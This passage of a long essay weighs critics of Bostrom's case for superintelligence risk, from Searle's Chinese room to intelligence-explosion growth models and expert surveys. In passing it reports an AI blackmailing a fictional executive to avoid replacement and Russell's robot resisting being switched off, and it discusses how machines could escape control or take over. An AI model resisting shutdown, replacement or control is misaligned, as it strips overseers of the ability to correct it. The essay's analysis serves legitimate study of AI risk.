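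Even if Searle was right that computation depends on an observer, the machine would be no less powerful. Banknotes would no longer buy anything if everyone stopped regarding them as money, but an automatic pilot would still turn the aircraft if everyone stopped regarding it as a computer, because electrical changes move the controls and Searle agreed that those changes are observer-independent. His first premise may therefore be true only of the word "computation". A blog post, *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), similarly calls the argument a semantic quibble, because our word for what a machine was doing would hardly matter if it were arguing with us about whether it was intelligent.

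The second premise does not follow from the first either. An observer can also describe a brain's activity as computation, yet Searle held that brains have real beliefs because of their causal powers. A computer might have real beliefs for the same reason, whatever program it ran. Searle had accepted this in an earlier exchange with the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, where he denied claiming that "a computer can't be conscious". He claimed only that a program alone does not guarantee a mind.

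To conclude that superintelligent computers would have no motives, Searle also needed to show that their hardware would lack the relevant powers of a brain. He admitted that nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry is essential, so he could not be sure of this for every future computer, even if it is easy to believe about a pocket calculator. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Searle reached his general conclusion by comparing human thought with a spell-checker.

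Levine thought consciousness must be something other than advanced information processing, because a mouse can feel fear and happiness and his MacBook apparently can't. The example counts against assuming that consciousness appears once a machine is complicated enough. But a mouse also finds food, avoids cats and remembers its way home, which his laptop couldn't do, so the laptop was not obviously the more advanced processor.

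Other critics reject the Chinese room itself. According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the symbols, and that system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that nobody had said they did, since the claim was about the system, not the man.

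Selmer Bringsjord argued against Searle's review of Bostrom and Floridi, and Pietarinen argued against Bringsjord in *What your computer still can't know*. Pietarinen claimed that what Turing machines can compute depends on somebody observing their output. This supports at most the first premise, and Searle's conclusion also needs the third.

### Danger without malice

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attacked the third premise before the review's cover date. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014), he wrote that Searle had it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Self-driving cars can hurt people, which is why Google worked hard to make its own safe. Hibbard expected a computer that ran the world economy to be much more dangerous, and he mentioned one that might modify people so that they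 approved of whatever it did.

Hibbard was slightly unfair to Searle's remark that behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes are wrong. Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain. Anyone who sets out to build a conscious brain and ends up with an unconscious one has failed, however well it behaves, although the unconscious brain could still be dangerous.

Searle himself asked who cares whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted on false readings from a sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The software had no desire to descend, in Searle's sense or probably any other, but all 346 people on board died.

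Bostrom's paperclip machine has no malice, so it would not help Searle to reply that he was writing about malicious superintelligence, not faulty software. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) complained that Searle had mistaken Bostrom's argument for a Hollywood story in which machines acquire human emotions and rebel. Searle considered a conscious person who orders robots to kill and a machine that decides to kill because of its own desires, but he did not consider a harmless order that ends in disaster.

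MIRI's example of an unwanted result was a loss at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when defective code made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. Nobody had ordered the loss, and the software had no motive to harm the firm. Losing money is far less serious than human extinction, but the example is enough to refute the claim that large-scale harm requires a real motive.

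Searle's conclusion is easiest to defend if it is read as a claim only about intentional destruction. If intentions require consciousness, then an unconscious machine cannot intentionally destroy humanity, but it could still do so without intending to.

Levine thought computers would not object to staying under our control, since they would not know they were under it. A machine without consciousness would feel no objection, but it could still act to escape control, just as a chess program doesn't mind losing but still finds the moves that prevent it. If a machine has no real desires, it also has no pity, which is one of the things that makes powerful people less dangerous.

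### From chess to long-range planning

Searle denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had literally played chess. He argued that Kasparov had to know he was playing and that a knight threatened his queen, while Deep Blue was not conscious of anything. MIRI replied by imagining a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. The person would care how good Deep Blue's moves were, not whether it met a definition of "chess player".

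Olle Häggström made the fullest reply in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, using Searle's concession that a program on a silicon chip could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström pointed out that the duplicate would need internal structures that served the same function as beliefs and desires. He called them z-beliefs and z-desires, after the philosophers' zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Since a person can come to want Manchester United to win the league, or to want humanity wiped out, the duplicate could acquire the corresponding z-desires.

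Häggström also gave the more ordinary example of a chess program that adjusts the values it gives to positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to favour putting both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Searle would say that the program had no real desire to move the rooks, but it would move them there anyway. Häggström asked why a paperclip machine could not acquire a z-desire to get rid of people in the same way.

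This is a good answer to Searle, but getting rid of humanity is much harder than doubling rooks. Chess has exact rules, and a program can play millions of games to find out what works, but a machine cannot practise taking over the world that way. An automatic pilot's task is even simpler, since it compares the aircraft's height and heading with the desired ones and corrects the difference. A machine that made plans lasting months would have to predict how people would respond, detect its mistakes and change its plans.

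MIRI allowed that we understand consciousness too poorly to rule out that only conscious beings can plan well. If that were true, unconscious machines would be safe because they would be bad planners. But Searle could not consistently use this defence, because he had accepted that an unconscious program might do everything that people outwardly do, which includes planning wars.

In *Nano-Intentionality* (2015), the cognitive biologist Tecumseh Fitch argued that organic minds can change their own detailed physical structure in response to events and that silicon computers cannot, so computers process information without meaningful thought. He concluded that we have little to fear from them. This follows only if a machine without meaningful thought cannot plan effectively. People now use AI agents for tasks that require many steps, so either those agents are already conscious or some planning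 does not require consciousness. This is weaker evidence about plans that last for years.

### What Bostrom needs

People who argue about machine minds often run together three questions.

- Is the machine conscious?
- Does it have real beliefs and goals?
- Does it act as if it had beliefs and goals?

Searle thought a computer might act as if it had goals, but that real goals required consciousness. Dennett, by contrast, held roughly that a system really has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. On that view, a good chess program really wants to win, in a modest sense, whether or not it feels anything.

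Bostrom's argument does not depend on whether machines can be conscious. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that his definition was "noncommittal" about consciousness. In a footnote he said that, contrary to Searle's view, a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", but that this seemed irrelevant to the book. MIRI pointed out that Searle's review mentioned neither passage. Russell's example of a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee does not require the robot to have feelings either.

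The philosopher David Chalmers had already set the objection aside in his 2010 paper *The Singularity* by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. He argued that if machines produced superintelligent results, they would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom* cited the paper as an answer to Searle's review.

Vinding argues in *Consciousness* that Bostrom cannot leave open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, because Bostrom's definition requires it to outperform people in practically every field. An unconscious machine might not meet that definition if some field, such as the study of experience itself, cannot be mastered without having experiences. But a machine that excelled at engineering, strategy and persuasion would be dangerous even if it did not meet the definition.

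To be dangerous in the way Bostrom describes, a machine must keep acting as if it had a goal across different situations. A video game villain acts as if he wants to kill the player, but only within the game. Claude's blackmail of the fictional executive would be evidence of the more dangerous kind of goal only if Claude kept resisting replacement when the details of the story changed. Researchers can test for this persistence without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness.

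Language models are something like a real Chinese room, since they can hold a long conversation in Chinese. This doesn't refute Searle, because he assumed from the start that the man's answers would be perfect, and better answers therefore cannot show that anyone in the room understands them. But the models also write software and give medical advice, and the results are useful or harmful whether or not Searle was right about understanding.

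### Stupid machines in a world built for them

Floridi replied in The New York Review of Books of 18 December 2014, calling the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" and denying that he believed computers think. In his view, computers are no cleverer than a toaster. They outperform us at more and more tasks because people have filled the world with devices and data that suit them. A dishwasher, for example, works well without washing plates as a person does, because we put the plates inside a box designed for it.

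Floridi also disputed Searle's division of facts into those that are absolute and those that depend only on how we look at them. Food fits neither category, because whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it. He thought information was similar, because whether a train timetable is information depends on both the message and the receiver.

Searle did not discuss the food example in his published answer. He insisted that all information depends on conscious minds, which either have it as thoughts or find it in things like books and computers. He also quoted a sentence from Floridi's book, "what is real is informational", which he thought was false as a claim about the world and trivial as a claim about only our concepts of it. Floridi had some reason to feel misunderstood, because he begins the passage by supposing that we have interpreted reality informationally.

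Searle does not address the food example, but it is a problem for his argument. Grass is food for a cow even if no conscious being, including the cow, has ever thought of it as food. Perhaps a signal can likewise carry information for a machine that uses it to steer. That would make the first premise harder to defend, though it would not make the machine conscious.

Like Searle, Floridi was not worried about superintelligence. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), he mocked both those who expect it and those who, like Searle, devote themselves to proving AI impossible. He thought true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible", because we have no idea how to engineer it. He offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a competition based on Turing's test by July 2018.

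Floridi's reassurance does not fit well with his account of machines. If computers can outperform us without understanding anything, then our ignorance of how to create understanding does not limit what they might do. Floridi could answer that they succeed only in surroundings adapted to them. This reply was strong in 2015 but is weaker now that language models have learned from books and conversations that people wrote for one another. In *Ultraintelligent Machines*, a later article that cites both Bostrom and Russell, he wrote that current machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which he put at zero, and that adding more zeros would never produce anything else, but machines' abilities have grown a great deal even if their understanding is zero.

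Floridi's *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Aeon, 2016) compares the future of AI to a dark room where people imagine monsters instead of turning on the light. His example of the dull reality is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon praising Hitler. Microsoft removed it after 16 hours. Floridi said it had worked no better than kitchen paper, soaking up whatever people poured on it. His point about its intelligence is fair, but Tay also supports Hibbard, because it was offensive without any malice.

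Dennett agreed that current machines did not really think, and he thought this was what made them dangerous. In Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he imagined doctors relying on a diagnostic system like Watson because it made fewer mistakes than they did. A doctor who overruled it would risk a lawsuit, whether or not the system was conscious. If people in other professions made the same sensible choice, they might give authority to machines that were "basically clueless" about almost everything outside their tasks. Ned O'Gorman, writing in The Hedgehog Review, was likewise not much reassured by Searle's argument, because people already behave as though computers had beliefs and desires.

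The dangers that Bostrom and Dennett feared are both possible without consciousness. Bostrom worried about machines too competent for anyone to stop. Dennett thought superintelligence was a distraction and worried that people would trust machines to do jobs beyond their competence.

### The value of a future without people

How bad a takeover would be depends a great deal on whether the machines are conscious. Suppose machines replaced humanity and filled the galaxy with laboratories, factories and works of art. If they were conscious and enjoyed their lives, some people would find that a consolation. If they felt nothing, nobody would be there to enjoy it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared a future like this to a Disneyland without children. If Searle was right about computers, a takeover by them would be worse than if he was wrong.

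Consciousness also affects how people should treat machines. MIRI compared this to finding out whether bears are conscious. The answer would hardly change the advice on how to avoid being eaten, but it would change what we owe the bears. Bostrom worried that a superintelligence might create conscious simulations of people, study them and then delete them, which he called mind crime. The makers of a conscious machine could commit similar wrongs by running painful tests on it or switching off copies they no longer needed. They might sometimes have to choose between treating the machine well and keeping it under control.

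## Is intelligence one quantity, and can it explode?

Searle denied that computers have any intelligence of their own. Other critics accept that machines can be intelligent but reject Bostrom's view that intelligence can keep rising. Some say intelligence is not a single quantity, and others say that, whatever it is, it will not grow explosively. The second dispute depends partly on the first, because nobody can say how fast intelligence is growing without a way to measure it.

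### Many abilities or one?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued in the online magazine Backchannel that superhuman AI is a myth.

1. Intelligence consists of many different abilities.
2. No single scale ranks minds on all of them.
3. So "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.
4. So the fear that machines will become smarter than humans rests on a confusion.

Much of Kelly's evidence comes from animals. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though it is dim in other ways. Nobody has a measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly expected machines to be just as varied. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a group outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

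The third step does not follow from the second. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on Princeton CITP's blog, uses the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who needs to run, throw and hit. These are separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is better than the blogger at all of them, so "better" has a clear meaning. A commenter objected that we know which skills baseball requires but are much less sure which ones intelligence requires. That makes it harder to show that a machine is better than us at everything, but it doesn't make the claim meaningless.

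Kelly could still argue from trade-offs, since he thinks a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist, like a Swiss army knife. This is true when space is limited. The screwdriver on a penknife is poor because the knife has to fit in a pocket. But a data centre has more room than a skull, so a mind housed in one would face less of a trade-off. People also wouldn't be much safer if the abilities that exceeded theirs were spread across a hundred cooperating machines instead of belonging to one.

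François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, gave the objection a mathematical form in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (November 2017). He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that in most of the worlds the theorem covers, past events don't help predict future ones, and a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is as likely as ever to land tails. Our world has patterns, so some minds can be more general than others here, even though no mind is general in every possible world. For example, a simple rule that learns from experience will do well with any biased coin, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it puts the chance of another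 head at about two-thirds. A person can also notice that a coin keeps repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, which the rule would miss.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* accepts Kelly's second point but doesn't draw his conclusion. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argues that any attempt to reduce that ability to one number will be arbitrary. On this view, a machine could have outstanding general intelligence and still make mistakes that few people would make.

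Neil Lawrence complained in 2016 that Bostrom's book never defines intelligence, which lets Bostrom use whichever aspect of it suits his argument. Bostrom's earlier account of intelligence as skill at planning and prediction is still loose. Lawrence preferred to define intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. He clarified the words "given task" after two readers called his original version sloppy. Because his definition depends on the task, it does not provide a single scale either.

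Lawrence also thought that slow communication gave human intelligence its character. He roughly estimated that a brain performs ten trillion operations for every bit it can share, while a computer with a fast connection performs about ten. People therefore do a lot of thinking they can never pass on, including guessing what others are thinking. If emotional intelligence results from this, a machine that communicates freely might never match it, and a machine that outperforms us in every respect might be impossible. But language models, which exchange data very quickly, have learned to hold sympathetic conversations by imitating what people wrote. How people acquired an ability may therefore be weak evidence about whether a machine can copy it.

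### Does the argument need a single scale?

Davis thought Bostrom's argument depended on treating intelligence as one number. He expected Bostrom to call this only a simplification, but argued that without it there was much less reason to expect machines to pass quickly from human level to superintelligence. Bostrom had borrowed Yudkowsky's observation that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a man and a mouse. Davis agreed, but denied that researchers would necessarily cross the smaller gap sooner, because scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the kinds of thinking that everyone shares.

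Rob Bensinger, replying for MIRI, said the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence and quoted a version without one by the philosopher David Chalmers. In that version, if people can build a machine that programs better than they do, it can build one that programs better still, and if programming ability goes along with other kinds of reasoning, those will improve too. The second premise is now the doubtful one, since a superb programmer might remain mediocre at everything else. Bensinger listed whether these abilities go together among the open questions. This is a more useful question than whether intelligence is one thing, because experiments can help to answer it.

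Davis also doubted that more intelligence always brings much more power. Bostrom's comparison with the apes relies on a small change in the brain that brought great power, but Davis argued that the much larger growth in brains before people appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, without a similar leap in power. Five years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, he still listed the relation between intelligence and power among his disagreements with Bostrom. On speed, he pointed out that a slow machine can do anything a fast one can, given enough time.

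Bensinger replied that saving time was what worried Bostrom. At a million times human speed, a machine could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Even a small fraction of that speed would matter against an opponent who will not wait, just as a chess player who needs ten hours to find each good move will lose on time.

Faster thinking does not speed up experiments, however. Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Experiments on cells take days, months or years, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Bensinger conceded a similar point about particle accelerators. The need for physical experiments is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure ageing in a week. It is less reassuring about breaking into computers or persuading people,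 where a machine can see the results of its attempts almost at once.

A large advantage in the abilities that decide conflicts is enough to support the fifth premise, that a machine with slightly wrong goals could be disastrous. Bostrom's list of these abilities includes strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technological research. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where they buried acorns, but that ability doesn't help them stop people from cutting down trees.

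### The limits of prediction

Lawrence's other argument was that intelligence must run into limits because prediction does. Any model of the world leaves things out, and the resulting errors grow the further ahead it is used to predict. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, making the initial errors a thousand times smaller would extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days. Eventually, extra computing hardly helps. Lawrence compared this to machine tools, which people used to make ever more precise tools until precision reached physical limits.

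These limits apply to people too, so in a conflict a machine needs only to see somewhat further ahead than its opponents, as a chess player can win without foreseeing the whole game. Lawrence's argument counts against stories in which a superintelligence plans every detail of its takeover years in advance. It does little to weaken the first premise, that machines can surpass human intelligence. Lawrence tended to agree with Bostrom that intelligence would level off far above the human level, and only doubted that the results would be unimaginable. Nobody finds it unimaginable that computers already forecast the weather far better than people can.

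Kelly reasoned that intelligence is probably finite, since temperature, speed and every other physical quantity are, and he asked why humans could not already be at the limit. But in speed, at least, we are far below the maximum. Bostrom pointed out that light travels more than a million times faster than signals in the brain. Even Cegłowski, who rejects much of the case for alarm, accepted that a natural limit on intelligence might lie far above us.

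### Three growth curves

Wilks dismissed Bostrom's growth formula as decoration, but it is a convenient way to compare the critics of an intelligence explosion:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power here means skilled effort, and recalcitrance means resistance to improvement. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, so that its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. How fast it improves then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

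- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out, and intelligence grows steadily in a straight line.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential, like compound interest.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

For illustration, let intelligence start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 1 per year in all three cases.

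| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after *t* years | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with *I* | 1 + *t* | 1 year | 9 years | 999 years |
| Constant | eᵗ | 8 months | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Falls as 1/*I* | 1/(1 − *t*) | 6 months | 11 months | 9 hours short of a year |

After three months the three systems would stand at 1.25, 1.28 and 1.33, so early measurements would need to be very precise to distinguish them.

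Bostrom's own illustration was a model of explosive growth. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a system in this model doubles its intelligence in seven and a half months and multiplies it by a thousand in just under 18, and its intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom offered the equations as illustrations and did not expect infinite intelligence, because he said their assumptions would fail as a system approached the physical limits of computing.

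Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If we measured those odds instead, the same programs would have improved exponentially. A change of scale cannot turn either of these into the third case, though, because a quantity that passes every level within a year will still do so on a logarithmic scale.

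### Does improvement get harder?

Chollet's essay belongs in the first row of the table. He thought that recursive self-improvement was already common, for instance in science, where better tools help people make better tools. He argued that, in practice, bottlenecks and other reactions hold such processes to roughly linear progress. Scientists had many more resources after 1950, but in his view physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century.

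Yudkowsky replied that the world economy grows exponentially, which refutes Chollet's claim that no complex system does. But the economy is a poor model for an explosion. Hanson put its doubling time at about fifteen years, and at that rate it would take 150 years to grow a thousandfold. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent record of science. He blamed human bureaucracies and expected a single machine to avoid their mistakes, but he didn't argue for this at any length.

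Yudkowsky gave more weight to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. Chollet had argued that if intelligence conferred great power, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that people all have much the same brain, so the most gifted of them are a poor guide to what is possible. No human genius could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero disproves any general claim that human ability sets the limit, but Go has exact rules and the program could play as many games as it needed, whereas designing a better AI requires experiments that take time and money.

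A later post from Princeton CITP drew the opposite lesson from chess, where large increases in computing bring diminishing returns. If designing machines is similar, the rate of improvement might grow only with the logarithm of intelligence. On Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would then rise almost as fast as intelligence, and intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. The post describes this as very plausible but notes that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess.

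Thorstad collected more evidence that recalcitrance rises. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Computer chips kept pace with Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only because companies greatly increased their research spending, while the productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen. He also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep, since a 1960 model of population growth implied that the population would be infinite by 2026.

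The growing difficulty of finding new ideas does not by itself rule out an explosion, because the number of researchers may grow too. Unlike a new drug, which does not help find other drugs, a more efficient AI can do more AI research on the same computers. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets AI do research 1.6 times as fast, and the next doubling requires 1.4 times as much research. Each doubling then takes seven-eighths as long as the one before, and in this model efficiency becomes infinite after eight times the length of the first doubling. If the next doubling required twice as much research, each would take 25% longer than the last, and growth would slow down. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns, so the disagreement is about the numbers.

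Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a job takes 100 hours and a machine can do 90 of them instantly, the job still takes 10 hours. Even an AI that designed chips in seconds would have to wait for someone to build the factory. Thorstad argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion are making an extraordinary claim without the evidence it needs, though he does not claim that an explosion is impossible. Bostrom can accept much of this, since he said only that an explosion was a serious possibility. But he also thought a transition lasting between minutes and years was more likely than a slower one, and his reasons seem weak compared with Thorstad's.

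### One project against the world

In "I Still Don't Get Foom" (2014), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson accepted that machines would probably surpass people at nearly all mental tasks and might make the economy grow much faster. But he could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could supply enough optimisation power to overtake everyone else within weeks. Better software helps to produce better software, but it also helps the project's rivals.

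Hanson thinks a capable mind needs thousands of good modules, so there is no single place to improve it. He compares this to industry, which needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging it by himself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that most innovation consists of many small steps, with only an occasional large one.

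The shape of the curve affects how much a small lead matters. If a rival starts three months behind the leader and recalcitrance is constant, the leader always stays 28% ahead. In the explosive case, the leader is 33% ahead when the rival starts, but by the time the leader reaches 100, the rival has reached only 3.8. These figures assume that the rival learns nothing from the leader, which Hanson disputes. He points out that a secretive project cannot earn money by selling its innovations. A large AI company can partly avoid this problem by selling one system while using a better one for its own research, but it still has to stop its ideas from leaking. Hanson's objection is a good reason to doubt that a small, secret project will take over the world, but it is less reassuring if many companies have powerful machines and none can control them.

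### Does AI already speed up AI research?

AI already automates AI development to some extent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions AI that found better training algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, and more recent systems that run experiments and help Anthropic write code for new AI. It calls these minor examples of partial automation.

The share of research work that AI does can overstate how much it speeds up progress. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. An explosion would require each generation of AI to speed up the development of the next by more than the last one did, so a single doubling of speed would not qualify. Faster progress alone would not prove that this was happening, because companies have also been spending more on researchers and computers.

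The paper argues that the time it takes to complete one round of improvement is crucial. If every generation takes at least some minimum time to design and train, intelligence can never become infinite by a particular date, however much each generation improves on the last. But it could still grow faster than exponentially. Suppose AI takes over making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The speed becomes infinite after four years. If instead no doubling can take less than a month, the speed never becomes infinite, but the computers are still a thousand times faster within four years and four months.

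## Too far off to worry about

An intelligence explosion cannot begin until somebody builds a machine able to start one. Many AI researchers think that day is so distant that the superintelligence books are a waste of worry. They may be making any of three claims:

- Superintelligence is impossible.
- It is possible but distant.
- It is too distant for anyone to do useful work on it now.

The danger would be unreal only if superintelligence were impossible. If superintelligence is far off, the danger would arrive later, and the claim about useful work is advice on how researchers should spend their time. Bostrom and Russell accept that superintelligence may be far off but still want safety research to start now.

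### Possible, but centuries away

Few well-known sceptics say that superintelligence is impossible. Russell lists this claim among several ways of evading the problem, and he was surprised to find AI researchers making it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (IEEE Spectrum), he cites a passage on superhuman robots from a major report by the AI100 organisation.

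The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, accepts that human-like general AI is possible in principle. Brooks (2017) wrote that he would never have entered the field if he had thought otherwise, but that people might not be clever enough to build it.

Brooks's main claim, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), was that it is a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Machine learning could label a picture of a cat, but it could not give a machine the knowledge that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. A Roomba cleans houses without knowing that houses or people exist. Brooks thought thirty years of work might, with spectacular luck, produce AI with the intentions of a lizard.

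Brooks later compared current AI to aircraft and human-level intelligence to the Moon in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. Aircraft transformed the world and kept improving, but no amount of improvement would have flown one to the Moon, which required rockets. Brooks says that in surveys he usually predicts a wait for human-level AI ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert.

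The analogy explains how AI could keep improving without ever reaching human level, but it gives no reason to expect a wait of centuries. Brooks himself says nobody knows how strong the gravity is, meaning how hard human-level intelligence will be to achieve. If he is right, nobody can be confident that it will take a very long time.

In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, but current language models write and correct much longer programs. His forecasts about robots have held up better. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, still expects no AI with a continuous existence like a mouse's before 2030, no robot as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. But a machine could fail all three tests and still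 be very good at programming and persuasion.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, one of the sceptics in the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, accepts that the danger is possible. He told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a time scale of fifty or a hundred years or more. In September 2016 he published a poll in MIT Technology Review to show that few experts thought AI threatened humanity.

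According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, people it has recognized for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The question quoted a definition of superintelligence by Bostrom and then read, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

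| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, 92.5% of those who answered saw nothing to worry about.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about danger. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni was counting one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence as someone who thought it harmless. By the same reasoning, Etzioni would have counted Bostrom too, because Bostrom gave late dates more weight than the experts in his own surveys did.

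"More than 25 years" could mean 26 years or a thousand. Even a precise date would not show whether the machine would be safe. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that his headline could just as easily have said that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would also have been an exaggeration, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

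The twenty fellows who answered "never" do disagree with Bostrom, but the poll doesn't show why. Some may have thought superintelligence impossible, and others that people would give up or decide not to build it.

Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still argued that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and that his poll had provided some.

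### The survey behind *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's own data came from a survey of four groups that he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. The survey, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), asked about a machine able to do most human jobs, a lower standard than Etzioni's. The dates and the chances of superintelligence below are medians, and the chances of catastrophe are averages.

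| Group | Answered | Even chance of human-level machines by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
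| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

About two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped organise or host. The largest group was people committed to building general AI, who might be expected to think it achievable. The combined figures, which Bostrom used in his book, therefore give extra weight to enthusiasts' views. A sceptic could reasonably prefer the two technical groups at the bottom of the list, which gave later dates and a much smaller chance of catastrophe, though 6% or 8% is still a high probability for the end of humanity.

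The published dates also leave out everyone who answered "never". Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which human-level machines would be 90% likely, and 28 people ticked "never". Counting those answers as later than any date would push the combined median beyond 2075.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the two surveys agree. The most-cited authors gave human-level machines only an even chance of arriving by 2050, 34 years after Etzioni's poll, and superintelligence would come later still. But Dafoe and Russell made too much of Bostrom's sample. They wrote that he had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 people responded, so more than half could be as few as 15. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) relied on the same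 group when it reported that leading AI scientists strongly expected human-level machines this century.

People who think the whole subject is confused may not bother to answer a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's "biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To check whether such refusals had skewed their results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machines earlier than their colleagues did, though Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three answers are too few to settle anything.

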